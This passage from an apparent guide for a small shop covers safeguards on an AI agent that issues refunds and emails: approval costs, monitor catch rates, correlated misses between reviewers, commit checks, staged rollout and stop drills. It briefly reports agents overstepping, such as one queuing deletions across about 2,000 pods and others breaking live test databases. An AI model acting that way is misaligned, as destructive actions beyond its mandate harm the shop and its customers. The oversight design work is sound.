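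Amplifying's *Coding Agents* gives much shorter times for 230 agent changes from May and June 2026. The median time to merge ranged from 11 minutes for OpenAI's Codex to 4.3 hours for Cursor. But the sample contains only changes developers accepted, and 44.3% of them had no human reviewer. People reviewed 38.7% of the Codex changes and 87.5% of Cursor's, so some of the speed probably comes from skipping review.

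Delaying changes can make mistakes larger. DORA also found that heavy approval processes lead to bigger releases, which have a greater impact on the live system. A shop that saves up changes to its records for a weekly approval meeting could have the same problem.

Long waits also give the agent a reason to search longer before it interrupts anyone. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that lacks a fact and can either keep searching or ask a busy person. The best policy in this model is to search until a certain number of attempts have failed, then ask. In one numerical example, the agent asks at once if submitting a question costs 1.5 units or less, after three failed searches if it costs 8, and after six if it costs 60.

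### The net value of a safeguard

Suppose the shop applies a safeguard to every action of a certain kind. A share *p* of these actions would do harm, the safeguard stops a share *c* of the harmful ones, and each would have cost the shop *L* on average. The safeguard therefore saves *p·c·L* per action. In return, the shop pays *d* per action for delay and review time, and *r* for each false alarm, which occurs at a rate *f*. It also pays a monthly upkeep *M*, spread over *N* actions. The net value per action is

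V = p·c·L − (d + f·r + M/N)

Strictly, false alarms occur only among the harmless actions, a share of 1 − *p*, but the correction is negligible when *p* is 0.005.

The next table shows three cases. All the inputs are assumed except the 13.6% catch rate, which comes from Anthropic's study of paid testers. The reviewer costs $40 an hour and spends 30 seconds on an ordinary action or five minutes on a severe one.

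| | Dry run, ordinary actions | Approval, ordinary actions | Approval, rare severe actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm, *p* | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Loss, *L* | $200 | $200 | $10,000 |
| Catch rate, *c* | 0.4 | 0.136 | 0.5 |
| Loss avoided, *p·c·L* | $0.40 | $0.14 | $25.00 |
| Delay and review, *d* | $0.01 | $0.33 | $3.33 |
| False alarms, *f·r* | 0.02 × $2 = $0.04 | Left out | Left out |
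| Upkeep, *M/N* | $500 ÷ 10,000 = $0.05 | Left out | Left out |
| Net value, *V* | +$0.30 | −$0.20 | +$21.67 |

With 10,000 ordinary actions a month, the dry run is worth $3,000. Approving the same actions by hand takes 83 hours and loses about $2,000, even before counting false alarms and upkeep. Having the manager approve severe actions breaks even at a catch rate of about 7%, so it would pay even if the manager did no better than the testers. The gain would fall to about $13 if each severe action waited 17.6 hours for approval and each hour cost the shop $0.50 in goodwill.

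The assumed *p* is plausible for changes made by people. The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, reviewed how financial firms make technology changes, using data on over a million changes from 2019. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, 1.6% of the changes caused an incident, and 14% of those incidents affected customers, which is about 0.2% of all changes. Major changes caused incidents 3.8% of the time. These rates include only incidents that got past the firms' own checks, so an agent with no safeguards could do worse. The shop's shadow run would give a better estimate of *p*.

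### How much depends on the catch rate

For ordinary actions, a 30-second approval is worth its cost only if the reviewer catches more than 33% of the harmful ones. The testers caught far fewer, but participants in two other experiments caught more. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who approved actions one by one let through 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the task, so they stopped about 60%. At that rate, approval would gain $0.26 per action before subtracting the cost of false alarms.

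Hossain and colleagues also recorded how long people took and how many harmless requests they refused, so their results can go into the formula. The last two columns assume *p* = 0.005, a $40-an-hour reviewer and $2 per false alarm.

| What the reviewer saw | Median time | Violations stopped | Harmless requests refused | *V* if *L* = $200 | *V* if *L* = $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 16.3 s | 45.0% | 8.3% | $0.10 | $22.15 |
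| The exact details of the call | 23.4 s | 56.7% | 10.0% | $0.11 | $27.87 |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 38.6 s | 67.5% | 12.5% | $0.00 | $33.07 |
| The same facts arranged around the combined effect | 33.2 s | 75.8% | 14.2% | $0.11 | $37.26 |

For ordinary actions, a better screen adds almost nothing, because the extra reading time and refusals offset the benefit. For severe actions, the best screen is worth about $15 more per action than the short description. A shop should therefore spend its design effort on the few requests where a mistake is expensive.

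The positive values for ordinary actions are probably too high. Half of the requests in this study were violations, and participants in the permission-policy study each saw about seven overreaching actions. At *p* = 0.005, a manager would see one harmful request in 200, and people who rarely find harmful requests tend to stop looking for them.

An automated reviewer reduces *d* and *r*. If it matched the 83% catch rate of Anthropic's auto mode, and each review cost $0.02 and each retry after a false alarm cost $0.10, its net value would be about $0.81 per ordinary action. That catch rate comes from coding actions, though, and refunds could be harder to judge.

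Some published rules leave out the catch rate. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) says an agent should pass a decision to a person whenever doing so costs less than the chance of error times the cost of an error. This rule is sound only if the person nearly always gets the decision right. For the shop's ordinary actions, it means escalating whenever the chance of harm exceeds 0.17% ($0.33 ÷ $200), so a manager would review all of them. Including a 13.6% catch rate raises the threshold to 1.2%, and she would review none.

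The rule also requires the agent to estimate its own error rate very precisely. Its threshold is 99.83%, so an agent that is right 99.5% of the time but estimates its accuracy at 99.9% would never escalate.

Reviewing only a sample of actions can be the best policy when errors spread from one unreviewed action to the next, as when an agent relies on a record it has already got wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this spread and shows that without it, the best policy is to review either everything or nothing. In a worked example where the expected harm per action is a third of the cost of reviewing it, people review about a fifth of the actions. The model also assumes that review removes the harm, and the right share to review depends on how fast errors spread, which a shop would have to measure.

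### Volume and the price of upkeep

Upkeep matters most when there are few actions to spread it over. With the figures above, the dry run gains $0.35 per action before upkeep and costs $500 a month to maintain, so it breaks even at about 1,430 actions a month. At 1,000 actions a month it would lose $0.15 per action, and at 100,000 it would gain nearly $0.35. Approval benefits little from higher volume because nearly all of its cost is the reviewer's time. It may even get worse, because a reviewer who answers more prompts is likely to catch less.

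Published upkeep figures for test environments differ greatly. Davis (2018), in *Opportunity Knocks*, reports a survey in which large companies had an average of 188 test environments and spent $682,000 a year on them, or about $300 a month for each. Davis was the marketing chief of Plutora, which sells software for managing such environments and partnered in the survey. He doesn't say whether the figure includes staff time.

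Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people in the industry for an Epoch AI newsletter that gives prices for the replica websites and apps AI companies use to train their models. A simple website replica costs around $20,000, and one interviewee put a high-quality replica of a product like Slack at around $300,000. The shop already owns its own software, so these prices apply only to services it has to replicate.

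At the high end, *Risk-Aware Batch Testing for Performance Regression Detection* (2026) reports that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, spends about $390,000 every three months on infrastructure for performance tests alone.

| Item | Cost per month | Cost per action at 10,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| An average test environment in the 2018 survey | $300 | $0.03 |
| A simple website replica, spread over two years | $830 | $0.08 |
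| A detailed replica of a complex product, spread over two years | $12,500 | $1.25 |
| Mozilla's performance-test infrastructure | $130,000 | $13.00 |

The shop's ordinary actions cause an average loss of $1.00 each (0.005 × $200), so a safeguard that costs more than $1.00 per action loses money even if it catches everything. The detailed replica exceeds that limit at 10,000 actions a month, but it would break even at 25,000 if it helped developers remove half of the harm. Sharing one environment among several teams reduces the cost per action, but Uber found that this limits how many developers can test at once.

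The shop can spread the one-off cost of a shadow run in the same way. At $40 an hour for review, the earlier 3,000-ticket run costs about $2,760. If the shop also misses $1,500 in savings while it waits, the total is $4,260. If the run leads to fixes that remove a fifth of the harmful actions, it saves $0.20 per action. Over six months and 60,000 actions, the run costs $0.07 per action, so it is worth doing. If the supplier replaces the model after a month, the cost is spread over only 10,000 actions and rises to $0.43 per action, which is more than the run saves.

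### When nobody can put a limit on the loss

All these results assume that the shop can estimate the average, *L*. Suppose that 999 harmful actions in 1,000 cost $200 each, but one emails the whole customer database to a stranger and costs $2 million. The true average is about $2,200. At 50 harmful actions a month, the shop has an 86% chance of seeing no such leak in its first three months. It would therefore probably record an average of $200 and conclude that human approval of ordinary actions wastes money. At the true average, the same approval gains the shop about $1.16 per action, if the reviewer catches leaks as often as other mistakes.

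The FCA's data suggest that failed changes cause a disproportionate share of serious incidents. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* reports that changes were the root cause of 7.4% of customer-facing incidents in 2019 but 24% of the high-severity ones. Agents have also come close to causing very large losses. Anthropic describes an internal session where its agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The automated reviewer flagged the commands before they ran.

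Expected value is a poor guide in such cases because the answer depends mostly on a number that nobody knows. If the leak cost $20 million instead of $2 million, the average loss would be about $20,200, and nearly any safeguard would seem worth buying. An average also leaves out the order of events, which matters because a shop that goes bankrupt in its fifth month doesn't collect the small gains of later years.

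The shop can instead set a limit on the chance of a ruinous loss. In this example, it should expect 0.6 leaks a year, which means a 45% chance of at least one. A reviewer who catches half of them reduces that chance to 26%. To get it below 1%, the reviewer would have to catch more than 98%, well above the rate in any of the human studies.

It is safer to remove the agent's ability to cause the loss. The harness can let the agent read only the record of the customer it is serving, refuse emails that contain more than one customer's details, and cap refunds at $200 each and $2,000 a day. A manager then has to handle each refund over $200, which makes the customer wait and costs the shop $3.33 for five minutes of the manager's time. But no single mistaken refund by the agent can cost more than $200, and the shop can use the formula to decide whether to check refunds below the cap.

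## Combining the safeguards so that one covers another's gaps

The $200 cap limits the loss from one wrong refund but doesn't stop the agent from issuing it. None of the five safeguards was rated "good" against all six classes of side effect, so the shop needs several. A second safeguard helps only if it catches harm that the first one misses, which depends largely on what information passes between them.

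### What each safeguard passes on

The shop does the shadow run first and uses its log to help decide which actions need approval. Suppose reviewers find one wrong decision among 900 small refunds to the customer's own card and four among 30 refunds to gift cards. The shop can then let small refunds to the customer's own card go ahead after automatic checks and require a manager's approval for every gift-card refund.

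A rule for skipping human review can look sensible and still be wrong. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) tested two such rules on records of past human reviews. The first, for code changes written by agents, skipped review of changes that touched only documentation and reused earlier decisions on identical changes. Only about 1% of the skipped reviews had ended differently from the system's decision. The second, for machine translations of Wikipedia articles, skipped review of short passages that had passed automatic checks of terms and structure. Editors had changed the text in roughly 63% of those passages. Some of the edits may have been matters of taste, but a team would want to know about them before it dropped the review.

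Next, tests in the staging environment reveal faults in the tools, such as a refund tool that pays twice after a timeout. Developers can fix these before launch, so the manager doesn't have to watch for them. Once the agent is live, the dry run or the private layer produces the result that the manager reads. Each of her refusals can become a new staging test and, if the mistake recurs, a fixed rule.

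### An approval for one exact change

After the manager decides, a program must carry out exactly what she approved. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, only this program, the commit adapter, holds the credential for the action. The system stores her decision with a hash, a short code that is computed from the content and changes whenever the content does. It also stores the evidence she saw and the version of the shop's rules at the time.

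Just before acting, the adapter checks that the task went through the approval its path required, that the decision was made under the rules in force when the transaction began, and that the content still matches the hash. If the decision reuses an earlier one or relies on an exemption, it also checks that the conditions for doing so hold. If the agent raises the refund by a cent after the approval, the adapter refuses to pay. The design cannot check whether the manager's decision was right. It has worked on past records and 999 artificial workflow plans, but nobody has compared it with a live approval system.

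*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collected 17 security advisories on approval flaws, all since fixed, in three agent products. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments that the approval screen didn't show. In the other five, something changed after the approval. For example, a product ran a script that somebody had rewritten after the user approved it.

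Each approval record has to include the version of the order it was given for, so that the system can check for a live approval of the current version before issuing a refund. Checking only that the version number hasn't changed would miss a withdrawn approval, because withdrawing it doesn't change the order. Checking the approval and the version separately can also fail. Suppose a manager approves a refund on version 7 of an order, a colleague corrects the order to version 8, and the manager approves the refund again but then withdraws the second approval. Both checks pass because her first approval is still live and version 8 is current, even though no live approval covers version 8.

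A strict version check also stops many safe actions. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, changed database records between an agent's proposal and its commit, for 16 kinds of infrastructure operation. The version check blocked 80% of the actions that were still safe. A check on the facts that made the action safe, such as "validation passed" and "not yet published", blocked none of them. Both checks stopped every hazard that the developers had listed. The version check also stopped three of five additional hazards that the listed facts didn't cover, while the check on facts stopped none of the five.

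The shop can use both. For a small refund, the adapter checks that the approval still stands, that nobody has refunded or replaced the item, and that the amount is no more than the customer paid. A new phone number on the customer's account then doesn't delay the refund. Merging two customers' records is rare and hard to undo, so any change to either record voids the approval and the manager reviews the merge again. Approvals should also expire after a set time, because *Approved Too Late* (2026) points out that even without any outside change, a running system can move away from the state in which an approval was valid.

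The version number has to come from the harness. When Zheng and colleagues let small models supply it, 4.9% of decisions ended in an unsafe write, because some models gave a wrong number that happened to match the changed record. The check also has to happen in the same database transaction as the write. For approvals kept in a separate system, Santos-Grueiro proposes a reservation that covers one exact action, works once and soon expires. The manager can't recall a reservation after the system issues it, so it should last seconds, not hours.

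When the adapter refuses an action, it should give the agent the reason. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, agents retried the unsafe action after 48.2% of refusals when they were told only that the version had changed, but after 1.6% when the message included the failed condition and its current value.

### Cheap checks first, people last

A live action should go through the checks that use the fewest resources first, starting with fixed rules, then an automated reviewer, then a person. If every check has to allow the action and no check influences another, the order affects the resources used but not which actions get through.

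Rejecting bad actions early saves the manager little time, because most actions are fine. If the rules stop 2% of actions, she still has to read the other 98%. She saves much more time when automatic checks approve routine actions without anyone reading them, but then she can't catch the actions those checks wrongly approve.

Whether she can overrule a block matters even more. The study in which paid testers and auto mode judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands gives enough figures to calculate the effect.

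| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had needed permission from both auto mode and the testers, 110 would have run. If the testers had instead reviewed only the commands that auto mode blocked, and could overrule it, 916 (87%) would have run, made up of the 116 that auto mode allowed and the 800 blocked commands that the testers approved. That is slightly worse than relying on the testers alone.

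Anthropic compared the two on the same commands but did not run them in sequence, so testers might have refused more often if they had read the reason for a block. Still, the shop should show that reason prominently and allow no override for the worst actions. Auto mode has a category of actions that users cannot override, including sending secrets outside the organisation. To do that, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

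### Why miss rates don't simply multiply

Let *M*₁, *M*₂ and *M*₃ be the events that the first, second and third safeguards miss a harmful action. If each of them can stop the action, the chance that it gets past all three is

P(*M*₁ and *M*₂ and *M*₃) = P(*M*₁) · P(*M*₂ | *M*₁) · P(*M*₃ | *M*₁ and *M*₂)

The second factor is the second safeguard's miss rate among the harmful actions that the first one missed. People often use its miss rate among all harmful actions instead, because vendors publish that figure. The two rates are equal only if the safeguards fail independently.

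In the tester study, auto mode's misses and the testers' misses were not independent. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 commands (11.0%), and the testers missed 910 (86.4%). If the misses had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed (13.6%), leaving about 100 missed by both (9.5% of all commands). They caught only 6 (5%), leaving 110 (10.4%). Under independence, a catch count that low would occur less than 1% of the time. With only 116 cases, the testers' true catch rate on commands that auto mode misses could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. A person who knew that an automated reviewer had already cleared the command might catch even fewer.

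The gap between 9.5% and 10.4% looks harmless, but only because the testers missed so much that there was little room for it to grow. It can be far larger when both checkers are good. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two checkers with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂:

P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

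Here ρ is the correlation between the two checkers' misses, which is 0 if they are independent. In the tester study it was about 0.09. If two checkers each miss 5% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, 0.25% of harmful actions get past both. With a correlation of 0.26, about 1.5% do, six times as many. In the worst case, both checkers miss the same actions and the second adds nothing.

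Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge factual claims and used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. They measured an average correlation between two models' errors of 0.36 when the models came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different families. With one type of classifier, the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs (8.9%, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs). With another type, it was higher (8.9%, compared with 8.4%). Each model's accuracy mattered about as much as the overlap in their errors, so using a reviewer from a different family helps little if that reviewer is less accurate.

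Dependence between safeguards can also help. A fixed rule catches a refund that exceeds the price of the lamp but doesn't take this morning's phone call into account, while a manager may overlook the amount but remember the call. She could then catch a larger share of the harmful refunds the rule misses than of harmful refunds in general. The shop should look for this kind of difference when it chooses a second safeguard. Measuring it requires testing both safeguards on the same harmful cases, including those the first would have blocked.

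### A rehearsal, an auditor and a fixed executor

PostgresAI, a company that sells tools and consulting for the Postgres database, has tested a chain of this kind. Its *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) reports that leading models, working alone on live test databases with two servers each, broke them 13 times. The company then replayed the models' changes through a chain with three roles. The Analyst, a model that can't write to the database, proposes a change. Only the Actor, an ordinary program with fixed steps, can write to the live database, and it first rehearses the change on a clone. Before the change goes live, the Auditor, a separate model, reads the evidence from the clone and approves the change, rejects it or sends it back.

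The rehearsal and the Auditor together blocked 12 of the 13 harmful changes and approved 377 of the 378 others, which were safe or unclassified.

The replay used changes that were already on record, and the company had not set aside fresh cases for the test. New databases would probably bring failures that nobody had designed for. Even with 13 independent cases, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about two thirds to 99%. These cases were not independent, since Claude Fable 5.2 broke the live main server in three of its five attempts at a single task.

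Grok 4.7 dropped some indexes (structures that speed up searches) because the main server never used them. A replica did use them for its own queries, and the change crippled it. The clone had the right layout, but the checks covered only its main server, so they found nothing wrong.

A successful test can also mislead the reviewer. After seeing a fast, successful test on a small table, GLM-5.3 approved a change that makes a column mandatory. This change locks the table while the database checks every row, so on a large table customers would have to wait. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the opposite problem and blocked almost everything because of ordinary noise in the measurements.

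A rehearsal report should therefore show what the rehearsal covered, including how many rows the copy held compared with the live table, which servers were checked, and whether other users were active. A reviewer learns much more from "Finished in 40 milliseconds on 128 rows; the live table has 90 million" than from "passed".

### When two safeguards fail for the same reason

Two safeguards can look separate on a diagram and still depend on the same thing.

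| What they share | How both fail | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| A model | The agent and the automated reviewer both take "tidy up her orders" as permission to delete them | Add a fixed rule against deleting orders |
| Data | The preview and the manager's screen both read a replica that doesn't yet show a refund from a minute ago | Recheck against the main database at the commit point |
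| Credentials | The agent finds a live key in staging, so neither the copy nor the approval rule holds it back | Keep live keys only in the commit adapter |
| A summary | The automated reviewer and the manager both rely on the agent's statement that the lamp arrived broken | Have the harness attach the customer's message and photo |

Sharing a model is the best-studied of these problems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models share a developer or underlying architecture, and when each model is more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a second model may catch a smaller share of them.

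Using a different type of automated judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared specialised decision models with general language models at grading against written criteria. The two types tended to make the same mistakes, and passing cases from one to the other brought only small gains. Grading differs from approving refunds, so the shop would have to measure how often the judges make the same mistakes on its own cases.

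Reliance on the same data or summaries is harder to spot because the reviewers themselves can be completely different. The limit that Chen and colleagues described for a single check also applies to several checks that observe the same part of a task. If a language model, a keyword filter and a manager all read only the outgoing email, they can all miss the same reworded secret, and a fourth reader of that email would add little.

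The PocketOS deletion shows the credential problem, since one token worked in both staging and production.

### Whether more safeguards can make a system less safe

The psychologist James Reason compared layered defences to slices of Swiss cheese. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that each barrier has holes that open and close at random, and that harm gets through when the holes line up. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations* attributes the holes in Reason's model to latent failures, which come from management and design, and active failures, which are errors by the people doing the work. In the shop, a token with too much access is a latent failure, and a manager's careless click is an active one.

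The Swiss cheese model is a good argument for layering safeguards, and it shifts attention from the person who clicked to the system that left that click as the last defence. But it can suggest that each added safeguard reduces the risk independently. If a shared cause leaves the same gap in every safeguard, an error that gets through one will get through them all.

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at nuclear sites can reduce security in three ways. The added protection can bring a failure that defeats the rest (common-mode error), each guard can assume that another will deal with the problem (social shirking), and people who feel protected can take greater risks (overcompensation). The design researcher Don Norman agreed in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) that many attempts to make systems safer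 weaken them.

Adding safeguards to an agent can also create new risks. A staging copy that contains a live key adds another way into the real system. A manager who knows that an automated reviewer has cleared a refund may read it less carefully. A team with four safeguards may let the agent handle $2,000 refunds, which the team would never have allowed with one.

These effects are a reason to choose extra protection carefully, but they don't show that it usually does harm. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards. The results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Common-mode errors could make the system less secure, and shirking made those errors worse, but overcompensation did not make the system backfire. Shirking mainly concerns the people in the chain, because a software rule that caps refunds at $200 works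 the same however many other checks the shop adds.

There is some evidence on overcompensation with agents too. Anthropic says that business customers who adopt auto mode ship about 25% more code changes, so they use the agent more. If auto mode caused the lower rate of serious harm in the company's auto mode sessions, that increase is too small to cancel the benefit.

Good early checks can also make the human approver less reliable, because she rarely sees a harmful request. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched simulated X-ray images of luggage for tools. They missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in 100 did. The testers' falling catch rate over long sessions is a different effect, because each tester saw only one dangerous command.

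Routing can offset part of this. Suppose one action in 1,000 is still harmful after the automatic checks. If the shop sends the manager a random 2% of actions, one in 1,000 of the actions she reviews will be harmful. If it instead sends her a 2% that contains half of the harmful ones, one in 40 will be, and she has more reason to read carefully.

### A full design for the shop

The shop first limits what the agent can do. The agent can read only the record of the customer it is serving, and it has no live keys. Its edits go into a private layer, its refunds and emails go into an outbox, and the commit adapter is the only program that can release them. Before launch, the shop completes a shadow run and a set of staging tests. It then handles each class of side effect differently.

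| Class | Route | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Local, reversible: case notes | Fixed checks, then automatic commit; the old version stays for 30 days | A wrong note that nobody notices for a month |
| 2. Shared, hard to undo: merging customers | A preview shows both records side by side; the manager approves; any change to either record voids the approval | Two people with the same name and address |
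| 3. Compensation only: refunds | Fixed rules and an automated reviewer; up to $50 to the original card goes ahead, while gift cards and anything from $50 to $200 go to the manager; the adapter rechecks the order before paying | A believable lie about a cheap item |
| 4. Irreversible: emails | The harness fills in the recipient from the order and blocks other customers' details; an automated reviewer reads the text; attachments go to the manager | A private fact in ordinary words, such as a surprise gift mentioned to the person who will receive it |
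| 5. Load and concurrency | One task at a time per order; a unique code on each refund, so that the payment company pays a repeated request only once; a $2,000 daily limit | A traffic peak larger than any test |
| 6. Several harmless steps | The harness keeps each customer's history across tasks; a refund within seven days of a change of email address goes to the manager | A thief who waits eight days |

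The broken lamp example shows how the safeguards work together. At 10:00 the agent proposes a $40 refund to the customer's card. The rules confirm that the order exists, that she paid $40 and that she hasn't already been refunded. The automated reviewer confirms that the refund matches her message. No manager needs to approve it, but the outbox holds it for an hour. At 10:30 the customer phones and accepts a new lamp instead, and a colleague records the replacement. At 11:00 the adapter rechecks the order, finds the replacement and cancels the refund. The rules and the reviewer couldn't have caught this at 10:00 because the customer hadn't called yet. The outbox also holds the apology email until the recheck, so she isn't promised money that won't arrive.

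This time the thief changes the email address on an account on Monday and asks for a $40 gift card on Tuesday. The request passes the rules and the automated reviewer because the order is real and the amount is right. It still goes to the manager because it involves a gift card and a recent email change, both shown on her screen. She calls the old phone number before she decides.

The shop can also estimate how many wrong refunds still get through. It handles 60 refunds a day, or 1,800 a month. At the earlier rate of 0.5%, about nine of those 1,800 would be wrong. Suppose that, measured separately, the rules miss 60% of wrong refunds, the automated reviewer 17% and the manager 50%. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate that all three would miss 5.1% of wrong refunds, or about one every two months.

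That figure is too low because the automated reviewer probably misses more of the refunds that have already passed the rules, say half of them, and the manager sees only some of what is left.

| Stage | Wrong refunds that reach it each month | Stopped | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 9.0 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Automated reviewer | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Manager, who receives a third of the rest | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
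| Small refunds that nobody reads | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |

About 2.25 wrong refunds a month get through, nearly five times the first estimate. The true number may be higher, because the manager sees fewer than one wrong refund a month and may stop expecting them. The limits matter more than the exact rates. The 1.8 small refunds cost at most $50 each and the other 0.45 at most $200 each, so the expected loss is no more than $180 a month.

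If the manager receives ten refunds a day, about 1,500 small ones a month go out unread. At 30 seconds each, reading them would cost $500 in wages and save at most $45 if she caught half of the wrong ones, so the shop does better to accept the loss from wrong refunds. The harm from a leaked address has no such limit, so any further money should go to the email route first, for example to replace free text with fixed templates where possible.

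## Introducing, testing and relaxing the safeguards over time

The design above depends on facts the shop doesn't have on the first day, such as how often the agent proposes a wrong refund. The shop can collect them by gradually giving the agent more freedom. GitHub describes four steps, in which the agent only reports, then previews its writes, then writes to a disposable target, and finally writes to the live system. Our shop needs the disposable target as well as the preview, because its refund tool might pay twice after a timeout even when the decision was right.

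GitHub gives no numbers for moving up or down. The numbers below are suggestions for the shop, with the last step split in two so that the first live refunds are small.

| Step | Evidence that permits the next step | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|
| Report only: a log collects the agent's decisions while staff do the work | 3,000 checked tickets with no harmful decision, so a rate below about 0.1% | A harmful decision; the count restarts after the fix |
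| Preview of writes: staff see the exact refund or email and carry it out themselves | 300 previews in a row with the right order, amount and recipient | A preview that leaves out an effect |
| Writes to a disposable copy | 300 test runs in which no wrong refund, edit or email gets past the safeguards | A double payment, or a key that works on the live system |
| Limited live writes | 100 refunds with none wrong, each matching its preview | A wrong refund, including one that the manager refuses |
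| Live writes within the normal limits | None needed | A warning sign that a test confirms, or a change that makes old evidence lapse |

After a fault, the agent should go back to the step that could have revealed it. If the agent refunds a customer who was owed nothing, the shop needs to review the agent's decisions again, because more tests on the copy won't help much. If the refund tool paid the wrong amount, the shop should use the copy to find out why.

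### Limited release

For the first live writes, the shop could choose a random tenth of its customers, cap refunds at $20 each and five a day, and have the manager approve every one. The agent could lose at most $100 a day in refunds. Emails would use fixed templates, since a dollar limit doesn't stop the agent from leaking an address. At three refunds a day, the agent would reach 100 refunds in about five weeks. If none were wrong, that would put the rate of wrong refunds below about 3%, or an expected loss of at most 60 cents per refund. That would justify raising the cap, but not removing it.

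The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator IMDA, suggests limiting a rollout by users, tools and systems, for example by starting with trained or experienced users. This suits a coding agent, whose users can supervise it. Our shop's customers don't supervise the agent, and if staff picked friendly customers to start with, they would learn little about how it handles the others.

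When Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, introduced coding agents in October 2025, it gave them only to its own employees, only for systems that were not critical infrastructure and had lower levels of data access, and without connections to outside tools. During this first phase, it built central logging and a route to approved tools, and had testers attack the new controls. The second phase extends the agents to other government agencies, then to outside contractors. Building the next phase's controls during the current one is sensible because the team can first see how people use the agent.

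### Testing each safeguard while it is in use

If a manager never refuses a request, the agent may be excellent or the manager may have stopped reading the requests. The shop can find out which by planting requests that look dangerous but can't do any harm. Anthropic's study of paid testers is a useful model because nothing ran when a tester approved the swapped command. The shop could plant a second refund for the same lamp, using an invented order that the commit adapter always rejects, and count how often the manager refuses it.

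With 20 planted requests a month, she spends about 20 extra minutes reading. If she refuses 15, her catch rate is 75%, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 51% to 91%. Collecting 20 real mistakes would take nearly two years, because in the full design only about 0.9 wrong refunds a month reach her. The planted requests should copy mistakes the agent has really made, because an absurd one is too easy to spot. Staff should know that the shop plants requests, but not which ones. The shop should also count how many harmless requests they refuse, in case they become too suspicious.

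Previews are easier to test because the shop can log every mismatch between a preview and its result. After a mismatch, the shop should stop automatic approvals for that tool until someone has found the cause, since a fault that adds postage to one refund will probably add it to the next.

The shop can keep a list of changes it knows to be bad and run them in staging every week to test the rules, the private layer and the automated reviewer. The list might include a refund above the purchase price, a merge of two customers with the same name, and an email containing another customer's address. Each safeguard needs its own run with the others switched off. Otherwise the fixed rules may stop every bad change, and nobody will notice that the automated reviewer has stopped working. The shop should also switch off the approval service in staging and check that refunds wait. IMDA recommends denying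 actions by default when approval systems fail.

Tests of access need to include indirect attempts to get restricted information. In one of IMDA's case studies, Knovel Engineering tested an agent at the property company City Developments using seven accounts with different access rights. Testers logged in with restricted accounts and asked indirectly about forbidden subjects, such as a hotel's revenue from an account limited to property data. They compared the answers with those given to authorised users. Our shop could have one test customer ask about another's order in the same way.

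A restore test shows whether a backup works. Each month, the shop can restore the latest backup to an isolated machine with outgoing email disabled, time the process and count the missing records. Suppose the backup runs at midnight and the database is lost at 6 pm. At 60 refunds a day, spread evenly, about 45 refunds would be missing from the restored records even though the customers have their money. The adapter would find no earlier refund on those orders and might pay again. The test should include importing the payment company's list of refunds before the agent restarts.

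The shop should also practise stopping the agent. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately, by cutting its network access if necessary (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). Summer Yue found out during an emergency that she couldn't stop her agent from her phone. A drill in staging would show how many actions still go through after someone tries to stop the agent.

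### Warning signs

Tests take place weekly or monthly, but the shop's logs can show trouble sooner.

| Warning sign | What may have happened | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval times fall from a minute to a few seconds | The manager has stopped reading | Plant more requests, and send her fewer routine ones |
| One reviewer refuses far less than the others | Her requests are easier, or she approves by habit | Give all reviewers the same planted requests |
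| Someone adds a broad "always allow" rule | Risky actions no longer reach a reviewer | Replace it with a narrow rule that expires |
| Previews disagree with results | A developer changed the tool but not its preview | Suspend automatic approval for that tool |
| Nobody has refreshed the staging copy for a month | Tests pass on old records and settings | Refresh it and repeat the tests |
| The payment company lists a refund that the adapter didn't release | The agent or a colleague has another way to pay | Revoke the key and find the route |

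IMDA recommends tracking the first two signs and how often people reject or change an agent's actions. None of these proves that a safeguard has failed. Approval times also fall when a better screen makes requests easier to read, so the response in the first two rows is a planted test rather than a reprimand.

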